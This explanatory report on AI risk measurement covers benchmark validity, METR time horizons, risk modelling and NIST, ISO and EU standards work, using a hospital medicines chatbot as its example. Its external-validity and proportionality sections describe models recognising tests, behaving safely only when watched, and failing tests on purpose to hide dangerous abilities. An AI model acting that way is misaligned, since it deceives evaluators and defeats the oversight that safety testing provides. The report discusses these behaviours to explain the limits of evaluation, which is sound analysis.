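- **Misalignment:** practices for the most capable AI systems conflict with established risk management, or challenge it.
- **Poor implementation:** there is agreement on what to do and it fits established practice, but organisations do not do it properly.

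Under this scheme, the dispute over what a robustness test should measure is a lack of consensus, and a crosswalk may well hide it because the documents use the same word. Mapping helps most with misalignment, provided the mapper is willing to leave cells blank or to label contradictory provisions "contrary", which is NIST's term for them. A crosswalk does not show poor implementation, because the mapper compares documents and not what companies do.

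Ziosi and colleagues also found few problems in some areas, but they warn against treating this as good news. They think researchers may not have explored those areas well enough to state what is wrong.

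## Why an AI test score is not yet a measure of risk

Even if two documents specified the same test for a medicines chatbot, a hospital that ran it would only have a score, such as 70 percent of 200 questions answered safely. MEASURE 2.6 of the AI RMF calls for a level of remaining risk that the hospital can compare with its risk tolerance. Getting from the score to that level takes several steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

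| Step | What the hospital must show | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From one result to a stable score | Reliability: repeating the test gives much the same result | Rewording the questions moves the score by ten points |
| From the score to an ability | Construct validity: the test measures the concept it is named for | The chatbot memorised the questions in training |
| From the ability to behaviour in real use | External validity: the result holds outside the test | Patients ask vaguer questions than the testers did |
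| From behaviour to the probability of harm | A risk model: an explicit account of how an answer leads to harm | Nobody knows how many patients follow the advice |
| From probability to risk | An estimate of severity | The same dosing error is trivial for one drug and fatal for another |

### Reliability and the margin of error

Any score depends partly on which questions happened to be on the test. If a test has 200 questions that are independent of each other, a score of 70 percent has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The 95 percent interval, about two standard errors each way, runs from about 64 to 76 percent.

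Test questions are often related, though. The hospital might write 40 short case histories and ask five questions about each. A chatbot that misreads a case history will probably get several of its questions wrong, so five questions about one patient give less information than five questions about five patients. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With five questions and a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. The standard error rises to 5.6 points and the interval widens to about 59 to 81 percent. If the hospital requires a score of at least 62 percent, it could be fairly confident that the chatbot meets that standard after the first calculation, but not after the second.

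Neither interval accounts for the choices the testers made. *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, notes that tests of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple features of the experiment (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). To estimate this kind of error, the hospital could reword the questions, have different pharmacists mark the answers and report how much the score changes.

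Many researchers don't report even simple estimates of uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on the fairness of hiring tools and found no estimate of variability 75 percent of the time. Only one of the 21 common metrics it examined could express uncertainty as a probability.

Variability can change the risk while the average stays the same. By legal tradition, a hiring tool has a disparate impact if it selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose two tools' ratios both average 0.85 and follow a bell curve across hiring rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for one and 0.10 for the other. The first would fall below 0.8 in about 5 percent of rounds and the second in about 31 percent, but an employer who saw only the average couldn't tell them apart.

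### Construct validity

A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, points out that a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) can give the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is meant to cover.

Nobody can observe "reasoning" or "harmlessness" directly, so researchers who want to show construct validity have to assemble several kinds of evidence:

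- **Face validity:** the test looks reasonable to someone who knows the subject.
- **Content validity:** the tasks cover all the important parts of the concept. A test of dosing advice with no questions about children would lack it.
- **Convergent and discriminant validity:** scores agree with other tests of the same ability, and agree less with tests of different abilities. If scores on a reasoning test follow scores on a test of factual recall just as closely, it may be measuring recall.
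- **Predictive and ecological validity:** scores predict later performance, and the tasks resemble the real setting. This evidence also bears on external validity.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of current practice. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for language model benchmarks left 2,189. A language model cut these to 522, and people read those and kept 445. Twenty-nine experts then answered questions about how each benchmark defined its concept, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

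| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| The article defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among articles that give one) | 47.8% |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| The article uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| The article gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The article compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
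| The article compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

The review's percentages are rough, because when two reviewers each read a sample of 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, only a great deal of disagreement could turn 16 percent into a majority. The review also covers only published research, so it doesn't show how well developers design their private tests for dangerous abilities.

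Bean and colleagues give examples of how a test score can overstate or understate a model's ability. The AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Also, 21.1 percent of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format, and a model that knows the answer but gets the format wrong can lose the mark. In a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, a formatting error like this would make the model look safer than it is.

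Developers can fix some flaws in a benchmark by removing leaked questions and correcting wrong answer keys. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that a reliable benchmark is only a means to a reliable estimate of ability. Many benchmarks are meant to measure mathematical reasoning, and fixing the flaws in each one does not establish that they all measure the same thing. The paper recommends borrowing formal models from psychology, where researchers have long inferred hidden traits from test results.

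### The time horizon, a measure under strain

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models independently, publishes one of the most closely studied measures of AI ability. Its time horizon expresses ability as the length of task that a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the staff first estimate how long a human expert takes on each task. For each model, they then fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the human time. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

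P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 percent of three-hour tasks and 20 percent of 48-hour tasks.

The construct validity of AI time horizons depends on whether the time a task takes a human is a good guide to its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises close to steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

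The human times are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in them could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, with a plausible range of zero to 60 percent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. These corrections address different flaws and go in opposite directions, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too long or too short.

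Another problem is saturation, when models solve nearly everything on a test. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but this was soon too few. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is much further from the estimate than the lower end because the test had so few tasks that the model could not solve. Cotra, who works at METR, added that staff had often guessed the human times for the longest tasks instead of measuring them.

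By June the test could no longer set an upper limit on a model's abilities, even when Claude Mythos 5, then unreleased, was given 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). METR still concluded, partly from past trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented evidence on how well public models do work relevant to AI research. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require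 judgement than at coding.

Measurement is hardest on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results on tasks like these depend on the judges, so reliability is again a problem. A developer that wants to know when its models could take over AI research needs evidence about tasks a computer can check and tasks it can't, because researchers both write code and decide which experiments are worth running.

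### External validity

In software development, a good test result does not always carry over to real work. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which a model fixes real problems in existing software, and automatic tests check whether each fix works. METR (2026) reported that many of the fixes that pass would not be merged into the software. A fix can work and still be badly written or hard to maintain.

The gap between benchmark results and performance inside AI companies may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because they are a commentator's own calculation and the companies' tasks differ from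 METR's. But even if the true gap were a tenth as large, a limit based on the benchmark would be off by a factor of three or four.

A test can also understate what a model does in real use, because users may give the model better tools, more attempts or a more effective prompt.

Few measures assess how AI systems affect people. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical principles from 257 papers. About 57 percent assess the model, 43 percent assess its output, and only 25 percent assess how users interact with the output, with some measures counted in more than one group. The papers rarely explain how a measure relates to the harm that users experience, or what value should lead to a change in the system. The hospital could therefore find many ways to grade its chatbot's answers but few ways to study what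 patients do after reading them.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. For example, a chatbot might recognise 90 percent of test prompts and answer all of those safely, but give harmful answers to 10 percent of the prompts it takes for real ones. It would then give harmful answers to 1 percent of all test prompts, but to 10 percent of prompts from real patients if it never suspected a test. The hospital could not discover this difference by adding more prompts of the same kind, because a larger sample would only narrow the margin of error around the 1 percent figure. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on a test on purpose.

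NIST treats much of this as unsolved. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published a list of open questions by Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*. They observe that many evaluations don't state precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Among their questions are:

- How can evaluators establish that a test measures the intended concept?
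- How well do tests before release predict performance, risk and impacts afterwards?
- How much do benchmark results depend on the choice of prompts and the design of the tasks?
- When can one AI system reliably grade another?
- How should evaluators identify, quantify and communicate uncertainty?
- What should an AI system's performance be compared with, including people who have AI assistance?
- How can researchers measure the effect of safeguards on what happens in the field?

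### From behaviour to harm

Knowing how an AI system behaves in real use would still not be enough to measure its risk. A model that can write malicious software causes no damage until someone uses it against a target with weak defences. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. The September report draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and concentrates on catastrophic misuse and some forms of loss of control.

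One method they discuss works through scenarios. For a cyberattack, the modellers:

1. choose an attacker, a target and a method of attack;
2. estimate how often such attacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does, using historical data from before AI assistance;
3. ask experts how those numbers would change if attackers had a model with a given score on a cybersecurity benchmark;
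4. run a simulation that draws values from the experts' ranges many times, to get a range for the yearly damage.

The risk that the AI model adds is the difference between the results with and without AI. Test scores enter only at the third step, and experts use their judgement to convert a score into a probability. Jackson and colleagues see the heavy use of experts partly as a way to make up for evaluations that don't measure what a risk model needs.

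A second approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. It can account for attackers who fail at an early step and so never reach a later one. But the number of probabilities to estimate can grow exponentially as the network becomes more complex.

#### How the uncertainty multiplies

The hospital's chatbot is a simpler case, with three factors:

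- Patients receive 120 dangerous recommendations a year.
- Each has a 2 percent chance of putting someone in hospital.
- The average stay is 10 days.

The estimated harm is 120 × 0.02 × 10, or 24 days in hospital a year.

Suppose each factor could be three times too high or three times too low. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3). The true figure could be less than one day a year or almost 650.

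If the three errors are independent, they are unlikely to all be that large and in the same direction. Because the factors multiply, their errors can be combined on a log scale. A threefold error is 1.10 on the natural log scale, and three independent errors of that size combine to √3 × 1.10, or 1.90, which is a factor of about 6.7. This assumes that the three ranges are comparable, for example all 95 percent intervals, and that the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale. The hospital's range is then about 4 to 160 days. If its tolerance is 50 days a year, it still can't tell whether the chatbot is within that limit.

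Most current risk models assume independence, but Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software evade detection, so experts who underestimate one ability are likely to underestimate the other. If each pair of errors in the hospital's calculation had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be about 15 instead of 6.7. The correlations are also hard to estimate, since a risk model with ten factors has 45 pairs.

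#### Nothing to check the answer against

Flood risk modellers can compare their predictions with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk modellers have no such record for catastrophes, because the events haven't happened and nobody has documented the near misses well. AI risk modellers need outcomes to show that a model is valid, but the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes.

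Even in cybersecurity, which has plenty of incidents, the records are poor. Reports of damage vary widely between sources, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Modellers also need attacks carried out without AI as a baseline, and these are becoming harder to find.

Researchers can check parts of a risk model. In an uplift study, they give some novices access to an AI model, give others none and compare how well they do on a task such as a hacking challenge. The result can confirm or correct one step in a scenario. Modellers can also vary each input to see which ones change the total most, which shows where better data would help. However, a risk model can pass these checks and still give the wrong total.

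The problem is less severe for common harms. Dosing errors happen often enough that the hospital could follow up with a sample of patients and replace its guesses with data. This would be much harder for a rare failure that harms hundreds of people at once.

### Ranking models and setting limits

Defenders of today's tests are right that a measure doesn't have to be perfect to be informative, and for some purposes the tests are already good enough. A breath analyser that multiplied every reading by the same unknown factor would still rank drivers correctly from most to least drunk, but the police could not use it to decide who was over a limit of 35 micrograms.

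Time horizons have a similar strength and weakness. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however he handled the human times. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if those times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that he could not test and that might affect the doubling time as well.

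Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon of 24 hours or more, and its newest model measures 12. If that measurement could be off by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, so the model might already be over the limit. The trend is still useful for planning. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, a factor of 2.3 equals a little under five months of progress, so the developer can predict roughly when its models will cross 24 hours.

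The developer could avoid part of the problem by defining its limit relative to an earlier model and requiring stronger safeguards for any model that scores well above last year's release on the same test. An error that affects both models equally would then cancel out. But this only works if the test isn't saturated and both models recognise it as a test equally often. The developer also needs some other reason to believe that last year's model was safe enough.

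Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give different estimates of the expected damage and still identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most, so a company could still use them to choose between safeguards. They also warn that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total expected damage, since each covers a small selection of the ways harm could occur. For this reason, a low estimate is poor evidence of safety, even though a high one is good evidence of danger.

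An organisation can allow for uncertainty by keeping well below its limit. British prosecutors also use a margin with the breath test, of 5 micrograms on a limit of 35. With an uncertainty factor of 6.7 and a tolerance of 50 days, the hospital's best estimate would have to be below about 7.5 days. A margin that large could rule out many chatbots that are acceptable. Song and colleagues argue for investing in measurement because more precise methods would reduce the need for large safety margins.

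### When a test is informative enough to require

Regulators have to act before a perfect measure exists. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. These evaluations burden providers, and EU law requires the burden to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply that principle to AI testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

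They propose that a regulator ask whether an evaluation is suitable, necessary and balanced. To be suitable, it must provide enough information about the risk, which they judge by four criteria:

- **Realistic:** it reflects the conditions of real use, such as incomplete information and human error.
- **Sensitive:** it can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it must be neither saturated nor so hard that every model scores near zero.
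- **Specific:** it is closely tied to the risk in question, for example by testing an ability that an attacker would need.
- **Rigorous:** it follows measurement science, which includes showing validity and reliability.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing power and staff time, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model. Balancing then means comparing the information with the burden, taking into account how risky the model seems and how large the provider is.

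Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three evaluations of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it shows the model which pieces of code contain the flaws, so success is only weak evidence of real danger. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers a wider range of tasks, but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym uses a larger and more varied set of flaws, which makes it the most informative of the three and apparently the most expensive. Each is the cheapest way to get a certain level of information, so none makes the others redundant.

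A regulator could therefore start with the least demanding test. If a model clearly fails even when it is told where to look, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, and testing can stop. If the model succeeds or the result is unclear, the regulator can move on to more demanding tests until it is confident enough in its risk estimate.

This is a sensible way to spend a limited testing budget, but it works only if a model that fails the cheap test lacks the ability being tested. A model that detected the cheap test and failed it on purpose would never be given the expensive ones. Before accepting a failure, the regulator would need evidence that it reflected the model's ability, such as the model's performance on similar tasks that look harmless.

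The criteria also have no minimum values. Mougan and colleagues say the regulator should decide case by case, with scientific advice, how far an evaluation must meet each one. They list the minimum amount of information as a problem for further research. For now, a regulator can use the criteria to reject a saturated test or choose between two candidates, but it has no agreed standard for deciding whether the better one is good enough.

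## How measurement standards for AI are being made

Before an AI test can become a measurement standard, people other than its makers have to be able to run it and get nearly the same result. For a test of how often medicines chatbots recommend wrong doses, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Define the quantity, for example the share of answers that would lead an adult to take more than the maximum dose.
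2. Write the procedure, including how to draw the questions, which settings to use, who marks the answers and how to state the uncertainty.
3. Have several laboratories run the procedure on the same version of the same chatbot.
4. Compare the results, find out why they differ and tighten the procedure.
5. Agree the text in a committee that comments and votes.
6. Publish it.
7. Review it after a few years, then confirm, revise or withdraw it.

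### Comparing laboratories

Older fields have a routine for the third and fourth steps, set out in ISO 5725, a standard on the accuracy of measurement methods. Each laboratory repeats the test several times on the same object. Statisticians then estimate the spread of results within a laboratory (s_r) and the spread between laboratories (s_L), and combine them into a figure for reproducibility (s_R):

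s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Suppose eight laboratories test the same chatbot. Repeated runs in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and differences between laboratories have a standard deviation of 3 points. The reproducibility standard deviation is then √(1 + 9), or about 3.2 points. Scores from two laboratories would differ by no more than about 9 points (2.8 × 3.2) 95 percent of the time. (The 2.8 is 1.96 × √2, because a difference between two results contains the error of both.) If one laboratory scores chatbot A at 84 percent and another scores chatbot B at 90 percent, the gap may come entirely from differences between the laboratories. Neither laboratory could discover this alone, because its own repeated runs would rarely differ by more than 3 points.

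The comparison also requires an object that stays the same. A cylinder of test gas stays the same, but a company can change a chatbot on its servers without changing the chatbot's name.

Government AI institutes have come closest to this kind of exercise. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download the model's files, so each institute could use an identical copy. The tests covered general knowledge, how often the model made things up, and performance in several languages. The institutes reported that seemingly small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages.

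The institutes belong to a network with members in nine countries and the European Union. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute about the network's meeting in Seoul. Shared guidance could reduce the differences between laboratories, but it is not a standard that an auditor could hold a developer to.

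### How long ISO/IEC work takes

The time horizons METR measures for AI models have been doubling about every four months. An ISO/IEC standard usually takes about three years to develop. If the trend continued, horizons would double nine times in that period, and the models on sale at publication would have horizons about 500 times as long as those available when drafting began. Public consultation on a European standard can alone take almost three months, about as long as METR's test took to lose its upper limit.

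The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42, has a 2022 document, ISO/IEC TS 4213, on how to assess models that sort items into categories, so it is little help with a chatbot's free-form answers.

SC 42 is writing a series, numbered 42119, for AI systems more generally. Part 2 is an overview of testing. By 2025 the subcommittee had also started parts on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and on the quality of generated text. The overview helps a tester choose among methods but does not define a quantity that two laboratories could both measure.

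### NIST's zero drafts

NIST lists standardised methods for evaluating risk among the top priorities in its roadmap for the AI RMF. In March 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", which are early texts that NIST writes with public input and then offers to a standards committee, so that the committee can start from a detailed document. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* explains that people kept telling NIST that they needed some standards as soon as possible and that a very wide range of experts had to take part. Doing both is hard because every additional group brings more comments to resolve.

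NIST offered four topics for its drafts and chose two. One draft covers public documentation of models and datasets. NIST released the first full version in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The other covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It was still an outline at the end of July 2026, more than ten months after the first round of comments closed.

When the testing draft is ready, NIST will send it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If SC 42 accepts the proposal, the usual ISO/IEC process begins, and NIST will have no more say than any other contributor. The pilot may shorten the drafting, but the committee stages will add to the time NIST has already spent.

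NIST's *Outline* (2025) is most useful on vocabulary. NIST uses *testing* only for a strictly specified, repeatable procedure that determines something measurable. *Evaluation* is broader and can include interviews with users. *Verification* checks a system against its specification, and *validation* checks it against its intended use. For example, a supplier could verify that a hospital's chatbot never gives doses for children, as the contract specified. During validation, the hospital might still find the chatbot unsuitable because parents use it most.

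NIST does not plan to prescribe any test methods in this draft because, according to the outline, the field is "developing too rapidly to allow for such standardization at this point". An appendix will summarise current methods, and organisations will choose among them.

A second NIST document, the TEVV-Athlon framework, takes the same approach. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations instead of one-size-fits-all tests. Two hospitals could therefore follow the method properly and still produce scores that can't be compared. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

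NIST has a narrower draft on how to evaluate uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using an AI system. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The draft's title uses the term "SI-Driven Uplift" because NIST now often writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".

### A catalogue of metrics

NIST also runs the *Metrology Center*, a public collection of metrics and measurement methods. Anyone with a free account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, can propose an entry by submitting a file that describes one metric or method. An online guide takes about half an hour to complete. Reviewers discuss the proposal in public, and NIST then considers accepted entries for publication. NIST states that listing a metric does not mean NIST has validated or endorses it.

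Some entries have exact definitions. Cohen's kappa, for instance, measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two pharmacists each mark 10 of 100 chatbot answers as unsafe, and give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, so kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. A hospital that calculated kappa would learn that its pharmacists need clearer instructions before it can use their marks to score the chatbot.

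Other entries leave most of the measurement choices to the user. "Compliance rate" is the percentage of prompts that a model complies with, but the definition does not specify which prompts to use or what counts as complying. The collection also has two metrics called "attack success rate". One is the share of hostile inputs that a model misclassifies, and the other is the share of cases in which an attacker correctly links a person to their identity or sensitive details. A company reporting an attack success rate would have to specify which one it meant.

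The catalogue is a good place to look for candidate standards. Before one could become a standard, someone would still have to set a fixed procedure and compare results across laboratories.

### A shared test platform

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform announced in July 2026, fixes the data, the metric and the scoring. Data providers submit a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs them all under the same conditions. NIST (2026) plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

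The platform started with three tests and results from a single model. All three tests involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). None measures harmful advice or dangerous abilities. NIST scheduled the evaluation period to begin in August. It wants AITE to grow through four phases to hundreds of tests, but has set no dates for the phases because the timing depends on its capacity and on how many organisations take part.

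Keeping test data secret makes a test harder to game, but it also prevents other laboratories from repeating the test and outside experts from checking its construct validity. Breath testing does not have this conflict, because OIML can publish the composition of its test gas without helping drivers pass. An AI standard might have to publish the method for writing questions and have a trusted body keep the questions secret.

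### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, imposes duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for recruitment or credit scoring. It sets many of these duties in general terms, for example by requiring an "appropriate level of accuracy". Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail, but they had not been written when the Act was passed.

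A provider that follows such a standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers. A provider may prove compliance in another way, but it then does not get this presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption begins only after the Commission has reviewed the standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, not when the standards bodies publish it.

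The European Commission began working with the standards bodies when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and formally requested standards in May 2023, according to its Joint Research Centre (JRC). Two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request and gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee missed its first deadline of 30 April 2025.

In autumn 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation, describes three of them:

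- The board postponed new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the consultation on the requested standards was complete.
- It allowed direct publication of a draft that won the vote at the consultation stage, with no second, formal vote.
- It asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish delayed drafts.

If the committee skipped the formal vote, it would leave consultation comments for the next version of the standard (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A published standard could therefore contain a known error until it was revised. The small drafting groups also favoured organisations that could afford to send experts. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance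 transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The first standard to get through was EN 18286, on quality management:

| Date | Step for EN 18286 |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests the standards |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | National bodies vote and comment on the draft |
| 11 June 2026 | Formal approval vote closes |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce publication |
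| 19 October 2026 | Commission announces the listing in the Official Journal |

Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the consultation dates, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* gives the listing date. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote in June, which suggests that the committee did not use the shortcut for this standard. The process took about 41 months from request to listing.

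EN 18286 sets requirements for how a provider organises its work, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer route to compliance with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. Because the standard is not a test method, a recruitment company can follow it fully and still have no agreed way to measure whether its tool is accurate enough.

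The cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, is closer to measurement because it is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. It was also further behind. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry shows that the draft went out for consultation on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, with publication planned for 12 January 2027.

#### The new dates

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Lawmakers blamed late standards, late guidance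 and delays in setting up national authorities.

The Commission had wanted to link the dates to the availability of standards. Lawmakers instead chose fixed dates, which apply whether or not the standards are ready, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes. This was the better choice because companies send many of the experts who write the standards, and under the Commission's plan, delays in that work could have kept postponing the companies' own legal duties. But providers may again reach the deadline without a standard for some duties.

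The sixteen-month delay also allows more untested designs to stay on the market after the new dates. If a company lawfully launches a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers, and has to meet the new duties only if it makes a significant change.

### Too early or too late

The old European fuel test for cars is an example of a measure that lasted too long. Laboratories drove each car through a fixed pattern of speeds, part of which dated from 1970. Carmakers learned to do well on the test, and the EU later based their emissions targets on its results. In 2001, cars emitted about 9 percent more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. In 2015, they emitted about 42 percent more. The EU began to replace the test in 2017, after manufacturers had designed engines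 around it and governments had based taxes on its results.

An AI developer could adapt to a fixed test much faster than a carmaker, which has to redesign an engine. The developer can train the next model on the published questions, or on thousands of similar ones, within weeks. The score would then rise whether or not the chatbot had become safer for patients.

Diabetes care shows what can happen when a measurement is standardised late. In 1993, a large American trial found that patients had fewer complications when they kept their glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, at around 7 percent. But laboratories used different methods and could get different values from the same blood, so a doctor could not be sure that a local result of 7 percent matched 7 percent in the trial. A national programme to align the laboratories began only in 1996.

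AI developers are in a similar position now, since each chooses its own test for harmful advice. Waiting also gives a developer a reason to keep a test that makes its models look good.

The diabetes programme aligned laboratories to the method used in the trial, even though that method also picked up other substances in the blood. Chemists later developed a more specific method, which gave lower values, and an equation to convert between the two. Doctors could use the imperfect measure in the meantime because it had a known relation to patients' health. No current test of harmful advice has comparable evidence behind it, so the case for an early AI standard is stronger for procedures and reporting than for pass marks.

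### A standard with an expiry date

One compromise is a provisional standard that lapses unless a committee acts. ISO's Publicly Available Specification already works this way. It is valid for three years, and ISO can extend it once for up to three more. After that, the committee has to turn it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

A provisional standard for the dosing test would give hospitals comparable scores now. A weak test would also lapse if nobody defended it, rather than staying in force by default. Drafters might agree sooner on a text they knew was temporary. The European shortcut was as fast as a provisional standard and came with a promise to start on the next version immediately, but it set no expiry date for the first version.

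Three years is still a long time for an AI test. Developers could start training for the test on its first day, and METR's experience suggests that some tests would stop being informative within months. A committee could also let the standard lapse early if, for example, several leading models score above 95 percent. Hidden questions that the testing body replaces regularly would slow training to the test but not prevent it.

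An expiry date also creates a gap if the replacement is late, as Europe's experience suggests it could be. Any law or contract that cites the old standard would then refer to a document no longer in force. Even if the replacement is ready, scores from the two tests would not be comparable unless laboratories had run both on the same models, as the chemists did with blood samples. Laboratories have to do this before the old test lapses, while the older models are still available.

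## How decisions are made when the tests are inconclusive

A hospital that wants to launch its medicines chatbot this winter cannot wait three years for a standard test of dosing errors, so it has to decide using the evidence it has. Deciding to wait can also harm patients, because they go without any help the chatbot would have given them.

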